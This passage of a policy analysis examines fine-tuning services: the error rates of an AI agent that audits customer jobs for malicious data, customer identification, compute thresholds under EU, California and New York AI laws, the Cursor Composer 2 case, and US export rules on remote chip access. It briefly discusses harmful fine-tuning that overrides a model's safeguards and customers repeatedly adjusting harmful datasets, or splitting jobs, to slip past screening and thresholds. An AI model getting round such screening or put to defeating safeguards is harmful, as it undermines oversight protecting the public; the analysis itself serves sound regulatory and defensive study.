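The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the assumptions. If 1 job in 1,000 were malicious, about 1 alarm in 19 would be correct. If the malicious share stayed at 1 in 10,000, the plausible range of false-alarm rates, 0.03% to 5.4%, would make between 1 in 6 and 1 in 960 alarms correct. For half the alarms to be correct at that share, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 18,000. Researchers would need to audit tens of thousands of harmless jobs to show that a detector had reached that rate, but Egler and colleagues used five harmless models.

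The detection rate may not carry over to real customers either. Egler and colleagues chose harmful jobs that basic data checks miss. Many real offenders may be less careful, and a simple filter could catch them without the agent. Others may use unpublished techniques, and the agent may do worse against those.

A platform could audit each flagged job again. If the two audits' errors were independent, about 1 in 4 jobs flagged twice would be malicious, but the agent would catch only 32% of malicious jobs instead of 56%. In practice the errors would not be independent, because features of the job cause many of them. For example, an agent that mistakes protein data for false medical information in the first audit is likely to do so again in the second.

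With this many false alarms, a platform can't automatically block every flagged job, but screening can still be useful if people review the alarms. At an hour per alarm, reviewing the alarms from a million jobs would take about 10,000 hours, or between five and six full-time reviewers for a year. A million jobs the size of the running example would bring in about $200 million, so a platform of that size could afford the reviewers. They would still need a way to tell the 56 malicious jobs from the 10,000 honest ones, and they would start with the same data and agent's report that produced the alarm.

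### What an identified customer adds

Knowing who the customer is gives the reviewer information that the fine-tuning job itself doesn't contain. If the protein data came from a university biology department, the reviewer could confirm that the department exists and ask what the model is for. Insecure code would make sense from a company that teaches computer security. Either dataset would deserve a closer look if it came from an account with no verifiable owner and no explanation.

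Evidence that is far from conclusive can still change the odds a lot. Suppose, again using an invented number, that malicious customers are 20 times as likely as honest ones to be unable to give a purpose the platform can check. In the example above, a flagged job has odds of about 1 to 178 of being malicious. If the customer can't give a checkable purpose, the odds rise to about 20 to 178, a probability of roughly 1 in 10. The platform would still be wrong to accuse the customer, but it would have a good reason to withhold the model until it got an answer.

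Identifying customers also lets a platform link fine-tuning jobs submitted by the same person. When a customer's data fails screening, Microsoft tells them which categories it failed in and invites them to correct it and try again. Most will be fixing an honest mistake. Someone who keeps adjusting a harmful dataset until it passes will look much the same on any single attempt, but the pattern may be clear over ten attempts. The platform won't see that pattern if the person can open a new account each time.

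Providers already let some approved customers operate under looser controls. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) says that organisations with approved business uses can adjust the filters on two Nova models in areas such as safety and security, though not the controls that protect children and privacy. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off human review of their traffic and the associated storage. Looser controls reduce false alarms for a company that handles sensitive material for good reasons, but they also make a mistaken approval more harmful. An employee of a real company with a plausible purpose may misuse its account, which the platform will be watching less closely.

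The audit misses 44 in 100 malicious jobs, and if one of the resulting models later causes harm, a record of the customer may be the only lead. The platform also needs to know whom to ask for an explanation when a check does detect a problem. When AWS detects a possible violation on Bedrock, it emails questions to the address on the account and may suspend customers who don't reply. If that address is all AWS knows about a customer, it can close the account but may have no way to stop the same person from opening another.

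## Whether thresholds in AI laws reach fine-tuning

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that put duties on whoever trains a large enough AI model. These laws apply based on a count of operations, not on whether a platform knows its customers or spots harmful data. Whether they reach the firm in the running example therefore depends on how many operations its job takes and whose operations each law adds to that number.

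### Counting the operations in a tuning job

Training on one token takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, carry the token forward through the model. Two more carry the error back from each layer to the layer before it, and the last two work out how to change the parameter. For a model with P parameters and D tokens of training data, the total is therefore

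C ≈ 6 × P × D

The firm tunes 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, which gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

LoRA needs somewhat less. The data must still pass forward through all 70 billion parameters, and the error must pass back through them to reach every part of the adapter. But the original weights stay fixed, so the computer can skip the two operations that calculate how to change each one. That leaves about four operations per parameter per token, or 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the firm's job. The adapter's own operations hardly affect the total because it has so few parameters.

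The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models P counts only the parameters used. GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion per token, so tuning it on the firm's documents would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a tenth of what the smaller dense model would need.

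### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models). As an indicator, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

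Suppose the developer of the firm's base model trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training then took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The firm's job falls short of that third by a factor of 50,000, or 75,000 if it uses LoRA.

The number of parameters is the same on both sides of this comparison, so for ordinary fine-tuning the rule effectively tests how much data the customer uses. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $10 million at the lower of Together AI's two prices. The European Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule wouldn't discourage people from modifying small models. It acknowledged that few modifications might qualify at first and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

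If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, so for models with systemic risk the substitute is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

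A well-funded fine-tuning customer could reach the lower threshold. With a 70-billion-parameter model, crossing it would take about 79 billion tokens and cost roughly $160,000. The customer could avoid this threshold if the base model's developer had published the size of the training dataset, because the customer could then calculate the base model's training compute. Customers who tune closed models are more likely to need the lower threshold, since the developers of those models often keep such figures secret. But a customer who doesn't know how many parameters a closed model has can't calculate the compute used in its own fine-tuning job either, and would have to ask the developer.

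Computation is harder to count in reinforcement fine-tuning because the model also generates answers, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the firm generated a billion tokens of answers and trained on the best 100 million, the generation would take 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than three times as much as the training. When the Commission assesses whether a model has systemic risk, it counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data that the developer discarded. For other models it counts only computation that contributes directly to changing the weights, so the same job could have two totals under the same guidelines.

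A job on a fine-tuning service involves at least two companies that might count as the modifier. The European Commission decides who the modifier is case by case, and says control over the weights may be a factor when a customer tunes through an API. On Tinker, the customer writes the training program and can download the result, so the customer is probably the modifier. A developer that tunes its own closed model for a customer keeps the weights, so the Commission might treat the change as the developer's own work. There would then be no new provider, because under the guidelines everything a provider does to its model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle.

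Under European law, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then puts it on the market is the provider. The duty can therefore fall on the client even when the platform's records name only a contractor. The Commission counts some internal uses as putting a model on the market, such as using it in a process that is essential to a service for other people. However, someone who tunes a model privately to commit fraud may never put it on the market and so may never become a provider.

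A modifier that exceeds the threshold has duties only for what it changed. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

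Below the threshold, responsibility stays with the base model's developer. The Commission reasons that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that it should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is a lot to expect when a few harmful examples can easily override a model's safeguards. Read literally, the guidelines might still cover a small fine-tuning job that overrides them, because computation is only an indicator of a significant change. But the FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test, and a company could reasonably rely on that.

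The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines as practice develops. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission published the text described here. The date may be a misprint, or it may refer to a newer version.

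### The 10²⁶ line in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act set a fixed threshold instead of a fraction. Both concern frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that New York took its definition almost word for word from California's. New York's version, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, counts modifications that "the developer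 applies to a preceding foundation model".

Fine-tuning therefore counts toward the threshold, but a typical customer's job adds almost nothing. In the running example, it raises the total from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to about 6.30004 × 10²⁴, still roughly a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A job of this size could push a model over the threshold only if the base model were already within 0.00005% of it.

The law is less clear when the base model is already above the threshold. The tuned version's total training compute then also exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and the law has to treat someone as its developer. New York defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing published after the governor signed the final text in March 2026. The base model's maker clearly fits this definition, and the customer might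 too, since it chose the data and started the last stage of training. On that reading, an ordinary business that spent $200 fine-tuning a large enough open-weight model would become a frontier developer.

Under a narrower and more plausible reading, a person trains a frontier model only if they supply or pay for enough computation to make it one. This reading fits laws written for the developers of the most advanced models, and it excludes ordinary fine-tuning customers.

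The case for treating the platform as the developer is even weaker. The platform's machines perform the operations, but the customer decides their purpose. If running the machines were enough to make a company the developer, the cloud provider hosting the platform might qualify too. Pooling many customers' jobs doesn't change this, because the thresholds apply to the operations used for a single model.

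California and New York require only large frontier developers to publish safety measures, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In California, these are companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Most fine-tuning customers would not have this duty, even under the broad reading of who has trained a model.

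The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to reaching fine-tuning services because, as Cooley describes it, it also covered models derived from a frontier model through distillation. A customer who tuned a small open-weight model on a frontier model's answers could have been covered, even though their own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The amendment dropped the distillation rule, along with a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. The European guidelines are similarly lenient, because they don't count the computation used to train the model supplying the answers towards the model that learns from them.

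An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuned models and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identities of certain customers. That check could have covered only the fine-tuning platform and not the platform's own customers, as in Egan and Heim's scheme. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers' risk assessments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and set up a working group whose recommendations guided the drafting of SB 53.

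### Whether small jobs add up

A customer could split a large amount of training into small jobs and run them through several accounts or platforms. Whether those jobs count together toward a legal threshold depends mainly on whether they build one model or many.

Suppose a company tunes a model, saves a checkpoint and later resumes training from it. The state laws count "any subsequent fine-tuning" by the developer, so every round belongs in the total. The European guidelines lead to the same result for the 10²⁵ threshold, because a model's total includes the computation that produced the weights it started from. Both rules count computation per model, so switching accounts shouldn't reset the total.

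The one-third rule is less clear. The European Commission refers to the computation used for "the modification" and doesn't set out how to treat a series of jobs. If each tuned version became the original for the next one, the allowance would grow every time. A company could add just under a third in each round, and after four rounds the computation behind the model would have more than tripled:

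(4/3)⁴ ≈ 3.2

A regulator would probably treat four rounds of fine-tuning by the same company as one modification. That would be harder to justify if four unconnected companies had each done one round, building on the version the previous company published.

Under all of these rules, fine-tuning jobs that produce separate models are counted separately. A software company that trains 1,000 adapters for 1,000 clients has made 1,000 small modifications, even if the total cost is large. If it merged the adapters into one model, the computation used to train all of them would count under the European guidelines when assessing systemic risk.

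Even where the law adds training jobs together, the principal may be the only party able to calculate the total. Tinker can measure how much computation an account has used on Tinker, but if the customer downloads the weights and continues training elsewhere, the second platform can't tell from the file how much computation produced them. The European guidelines rely on providers to monitor and estimate their own computation. Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud providers to compare customer lists in encrypted form could be extended to fine-tuning platforms, but it would match only the names on the accounts, so two contractors working for the same client would look like unrelated customers.

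Splitting matters mainly to companies that spend millions modifying a model. At least one of them says it used more computation for the modification than the original developer used to train the base model.

### A modification larger than the original

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying what it was built on. Within hours, a developer intercepted the tool's traffic and found an identifier pointing to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (VentureBeat, *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*). Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake.

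According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued K2.5's pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning to coding tasks, in which the model edited files and ran commands as it would in the finished product. Cursor updated all the weights in this stage instead of training an adapter.

Fireworks AI, a platform that hosts and tunes models, did part of the work. According to the technical report, Fireworks ran the current model to produce attempts at the coding tasks, while a separate training cluster calculated the changes to the weights. After each step, the cluster uploaded the changes to shared storage, and Fireworks used them to update its copies of the model. Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2* also describes the company's contribution as inference. Both accounts give Fireworks a narrower role than Moonshot's statement,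 quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor used the platform's "hosted RL and inference", which might suggest that Fireworks carried out the training.

Composer 2 is therefore an example of a company dividing one training run among suppliers rather than buying all its training from a fine-tuning service. A cloud provider that tried to classify the workload on Fireworks' machines would probably have seen a model answering requests.

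Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. By his account, Cursor's training used about three times as much computation as the base model, or about nine times the European threshold of one third. This is an exception to Heim and Koessler's finding that fine-tuning usually adds little to the total.

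The figure is Cursor's own claim, and Cursor has a reason to emphasise its contribution because it wants a reputation as a serious research laboratory. But it would have to have overstated its computation ninefold for the true amount to fall to the one-third line. The result would also stay the same if the Commission ignored the computation that Fireworks used to generate answers. Even if that were 85% of Cursor's total, the remainder would still be almost half the computation used in the original training.

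Comparing Composer 2 with the fixed thresholds requires an estimate of K2.5's training compute. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Synopticon Research's *AI Market Intelligence* (2026), an unsigned market analysis, puts K2.5's training data at 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any computation inherited from an earlier Kimi model would add to this. The table applies the legal tests to that estimate and to the running example.

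| Test | Running example | Composer 2, on Cursor's claimed share |
|---|---|---|
| European one-third rule: computation in the modification | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ against a line of 2.1 × 10²⁴: far below | 8.6 × 10²⁴ against a line of 9.6 × 10²³: nine times above |
| European presumption of systemic risk: total above 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴: below | 1.15 × 10²⁵: slightly above |
| SB 53 and RAISE: total above 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁴: below | 1.15 × 10²⁵: below |

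Under the European test, Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2, and Moonshot would be responsible for K2.5. Cursor would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. This assumes that Cursor offers the model in Europe and that the model counts as general-purpose. Cursor could argue that a coding model is too specialized to count, since the Commission excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. But the Commission treats code as a form of text, and Composer 2 can also write plans, search the web and answer questions.

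The systemic-risk result is much less certain, because the estimated total is only 15% above the threshold and the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. If Cursor crossed the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission, but could try to show that Composer 2 doesn't match the most advanced models.

Few customers could afford a modification of this size. Synopticon Research estimates that Composer 2 and its base cost $35 million to $44 million to train, depending on the interpretation of Cursor's reference to a "4x scale-up". Cursor then modified the same version of K2.5 more heavily to build its next model, Composer 2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, the company says that 85% of the computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That would make the modification nearly six times as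 large as the original training, and 17 times the European threshold.

To apply the one-third rule to Composer 2, a regulator would need to know which model Cursor started from and how much computation it added. The public learned which model it was because a developer intercepted traffic that had been hidden with Cursor's previous model, and learned the amount of computation because a Cursor executive volunteered it. Fireworks knew the base model because it was running that model, but it had no direct measure of the work on the training cluster. The Commission can now demand this information from a provider, but it first needs a reason to suspect that a company has become a provider.

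## Whether United States rules on rented computing reach fine-tuning services

The European and state laws apply based on how much computation went into a model, while United States rules on rented computing apply based on who is using American technology and where the chips are. The rules on rented computing could therefore apply to a foreign-owned customer whose model is too small for any AI law to cover.

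### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American servers, and the reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Commerce would have imposed both under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

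President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the immediate basis for the training reports. The 2021 order did not depend on Biden's, but the bureau appears never to have made the proposal a binding rule. The proposal had drawn many objections over cost and privacy.

The proposal probably wouldn't have covered fine-tuning services anyway. It defined IaaS as computing on which the customer can run software that is "not predefined", including operating systems and applications. A rented cluster of H100 chips clearly meets that definition, but a service that takes a file of examples and returns a tuned model probably doesn't, because the customer supplies data and a few settings while the provider's own program does the training.

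Tinker is a harder case because its customers write their own training programs. But Tinker's machines carry out only the functions that Thinking Machines Lab has defined, and a customer can't install an operating system or start its own program on them. The proposed definition depends on what software the customer can run, not what it can achieve. A customer who can combine these functions freely arguably gets most of what it would get by renting chips, which is a reasonable argument for changing the definition.

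If fine-tuning isn't infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the platform has no duty to identify its customers. The proposal's terms on foreign resellers wouldn't change this, because they would have required American providers to ensure identity checks only by foreign companies that resold their IaaS. A foreign fine-tuning platform on an American cloud would be selling something else, so the cloud would treat it as an ordinary foreign customer and check its identity, without ensuring that it checked its own customers. An American platform would not count as a foreign customer.

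### Why renting chips was not an export

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security held that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its rules, because the provider sends the user none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this position and calls it widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

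A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could therefore apparently rent time on them. In October 2023 the bureau restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it didn't expressly say that this covered a Chinese company using the chips over the internet. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and companies there built data centres to supply computing to China.

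Fine-tuning never fitted the old reasoning perfectly. A customer who rents chips receives only the use of them, but a fine-tuning customer may also download an adapter, a file that the platform sends across a border. The guidance on computing capacity didn't settle whether that file was a controlled item.

### The January 2026 licensing rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security first set conditions on remote users in a rule about selling chips to China. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Under it, the bureau reviews applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The rule covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and their total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of computing power, must be below 21,000.

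In return, the exporter must describe the KYC procedures the receiving company will use to keep prohibited parties, such as military users, from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any intended IaaS remote users who are located in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule refers to "Infrastructure as a Service (including AI model training and inference)". A company selling training on these chips would struggle to argue that it doesn't provide IaaS. But the rule doesn't define IaaS, and the phrase appears in the bureau's explanation of the conditions, not in the conditions themselves.

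Another condition could affect fine-tuning directly. If the company receiving the chips provides IaaS, the exporter must verify that the company will not transfer model weights trained on those chips to an end user whom the licence application did not disclose, unless the bureau authorises it. Suppose a platform in China imports H200s under such a licence and lets customers download their adapters. Read strictly, each download transfers trained weights, so the exporter would have had to name the customer before the chips left the United States. A service with open sign-up could hardly comply. The bureau may not have meant the condition to cover customers downloading their own models, but it contains no exception for them.

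Few platforms will face that problem, because the conditions apply only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The conditions don't cover a platform that rents chips in Japan or Malaysia and sells tuning to Chinese companies, so reaching such platforms took another rule.

### What the November 2026 rule restricts

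The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the government collects comments. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries. It uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI, following an executive order.

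A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the sender knows that the centre gives or will give restricted companies access to an "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance) above 12 million. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's German subsidiary is therefore restricted.

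TPP comes from a chip's peak speed. A chip that can perform R trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on numbers b bits long has

TPP = 2 × R × b

An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would exceed it. As chips improve, a restricted company will be able to use fewer and fewer of them unless the bureau raises the limit.

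A limit of 757 H100s still allows a lot of fine-tuning. Running for a year at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for more than 220,000 jobs like the running example. If a Chinese company owned the firm in that example, the firm's job would use one H100, about 0.13% of the limit, for 29 hours. A restricted customer buying ordinary tuning jobs would not reach the limit alone. The rule can affect the platform only if the jobs of many customers count together, or if using part of a large pool counts as access to all of it.

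The limit covers "linked data centres" as well as single sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that these are facilities whose networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A data centre company therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting its chips between linked buildings. It is less clear how the limit applies when a fine-tuning platform rents from two unrelated cloud providers and uses its own software to move jobs between them. The platform has arguably linked the sites, but neither provider can see how much computing it rents from the other.

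The rule exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The arrangement must be reported to the bureau. The exemption excludes systems designed or used to generate new content, so it would rarely cover the tuning of a language model. Companies can't use the usual licence exceptions, and the bureau will consider applications case by case.

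### Access through a fine-tuning platform

Suppose an American company rents 2,000 H100s in a Japanese data centre to run a fine-tuning platform, and some of its customers have Chinese parent companies. These customers have no contract with the data centre and can't run their own software on its chips, so it isn't clear that the data centre provides them with anything.

The control's wording suggests that it could reach fine-tuning services. It covers computing provided "to or for" restricted companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as covering "direct or indirect access". A fine-tuning platform trains a model on its own machines for the customer who ordered it, so the computing is provided "for" that customer even if it isn't provided "to" them. The control doesn't depend on whether the customer can run software that isn't predefined.

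The bureau's preamble, which explains the rule but is not part of the regulation, is more specific. As quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it extends the control to a data centre that gives access to an unrestricted customer who is "training SI models for, or participating in the training of SI models for", a restricted company. Providing models to a restricted company also counts. This comes close to describing a fine-tuning service, where the platform is the unrestricted customer and trains models for other companies or helps them train their own. A court could give a preamble less weight than the regulation, but a data centre that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

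Law firms read the rule similarly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule "looks through the direct customer". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a licence is required when restricted companies receive models trained or supplied through remote access. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask, among other things, whether an intermediary provides "model-training services" to a restricted company.

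None of these firms specifically analyses fine-tuning. The inference that the rule covers it is strong, because fine-tuning is a form of training in both ordinary and technical usage. The best counterargument is that the bureau's stated purpose is to prevent restricted companies from training or running "advanced" models, and an adapter that sorts financial news isn't one. But the preamble's passage on intermediaries refers to models in general, and the rule already deals with small uses through the 12 million limit.

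### How to count a shared pool

Even if a data centre accepts that a platform's restricted customers count towards the limit, it still has to work out how much capacity they have. The word "access" suggests that the limit applies to the number of chips a customer can use, not to how long it uses them. On that reading, a data centre would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company for an afternoon, but not to rent 700 to the same company for a year.

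That works for a customer who rents particular chips. In a shared pool like Tinker's, no chip belongs to any one customer. The platform could instead divide the pool's capacity by work done. For supervised jobs, customer i's share of the work is

s_i = (P_i × D_i) / Σ(P_j × D_j)

where P is the number of parameters the base model uses for each token, D is the number of tokens, and the sum covers every customer in the pool. The platform has these figures in its billing records.

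The 2,000 H100s in the example have an aggregate TPP of 31.7 million. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese-owned customers each account for 2% of the work on average, and together account for 45% in their busiest hour. How much of the TPP is attributed to them depends on the method of calculation.

| Method | Aggregate TPP counted | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool, since any job may run on any part of it | 31.7 million | Yes |
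| The ten customers' combined share in their busiest hour | 14.2 million | Yes |
| The ten customers' combined average share | 6.3 million | No |
| Each customer's average share, taken separately | 0.6 million | No |

Counting the whole pool would be harsh, because one Chinese-owned customer with a $200 job would push the data centre over the limit. It would also go against the limit's purpose, which is to leave small users alone. But the rule doesn't exclude this method, which needs the least information.

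Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether access for separate restricted customers has to be combined. The bureau's explanation refers in one place to computing provided to "an entity" and in another to "companies". Combining customers would cover a data centre that did most of its business with small Chinese firms. Counting them separately fits the worry about advanced models better, since ten unrelated firms with small adapters are not equivalent to one frontier developer.

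Morrison Foerster advises companies to document whatever method they choose. Its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. A platform could similarly keep those customers on a fixed group of 700 H100s, with a TPP of 11.1 million. This would put it under the limit by any method in the table, provided the data centre had no other restricted customers to count. However, the platform would lose some of the savings from sharing machines, and it would have to know which customers to move.

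Putting that group in its own small data centre could cause a different problem. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the October 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China already applies when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the centre's total computing. This test has no 12 million minimum. Ten unrelated customers probably wouldn't count as one main user, but a single large customer in a small data centre might.

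### Who has to ask the customer

The rule puts duties on whoever sends, transfers or holds the hardware, but none directly on a fine-tuning platform that only rents it. A platform that owned servers housed in someone else's building would have duties under the rule, because it would hold the chips itself.

A chip seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which includes being aware that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, the seller has to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

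In the Japanese example, Nvidia or a server maker asks the data centre about its customers. The data centre replies that its tenant is an American fine-tuning platform with American owners. That might satisfy the duty to check ownership, because the platform is the data centre's customer. But the data centre also has to consider whether the platform trains models for restricted companies, and only the platform can tell it that. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect operators will need to change their contracts with customers, and perhaps have those customers change the contracts with their own customers.

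The rule therefore gives the other companies in the chain a reason to care whether a platform knows who its customers are. A platform with 2,000 H100s can't show that its restricted customers are below the limit if it doesn't know which customers are restricted. A platform that rents only 500 H100s can't exceed the limit by itself, whoever its customers are, although the data centre may still have to count the restricted customers of its other tenants as well.

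Under the November rule, a platform needs to know where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but platforms don't collect this under their existing terms. Tinker's customers confirm that no party on a sanctions or export list owns half of them, but most Chinese companies aren't on any such list. Anthropic's ban on customers with majority Chinese owners is closer to the rule's test.

If a Chinese company hires a consultancy in Singapore, which opens the account, the computing is still "for" the Chinese company, but a check of the consultancy's ownership would miss this. If the consultancy lied convincingly about its client, nobody higher in the chain would have the knowledge that the control requires.

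The duties continue after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts providing restricted companies with more than the limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips stay where they are, and the owner or operator needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that anyone who ships covered chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement. For a fine-tuning platform, the change could come from a few new customers signing up, or from a Chinese company buying an existing customer, which a check at sign-up would miss.

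Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. Applying by that date isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant", though WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12 million limit.

All of this concerns data centres abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the November rule doesn't by its terms reach computing rented in an American data centre, because the chips there have not left the country. If the platform moved its 2,000 H100s from Japan to Texas, it could tune the same models for the same Chinese-owned customers without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. The 2024 proposal would have applied to American clouds, but in this case the cloud would have identified its customer as an American platform.

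### The model that the customer takes away

The November rule also formally removed a control on model weights, along with most of the rest of the framework that created it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list of controlled exports in January 2025, days before Biden left office. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the framework.

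The deletion changes little for the firm in the running example, because its base model is open-weight and the control covered only closed models. It matters more for a developer that might one day give customers the weights of a tuned version of an advanced closed model. No control specific to weights would now apply to that export, although other export rules and sanctions still could.

Current policy therefore focuses on the chips used to produce a model rather than on the model itself. The January 2026 conditions are an exception because they limit transfers of weights trained on chips exported to China. The November preamble may be another. It counts an unrestricted customer that provides models to a restricted company, so delivering a model could affect whether the data centre needs a licence. The preamble doesn't specify how much computing to count when one model goes to both restricted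 and unrestricted companies.

### Whether the bureau had the authority

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the November rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate the export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country of items under US jurisdiction. WilmerHale doubts that this authority covers every part of the rule. The bureau had long said that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers.

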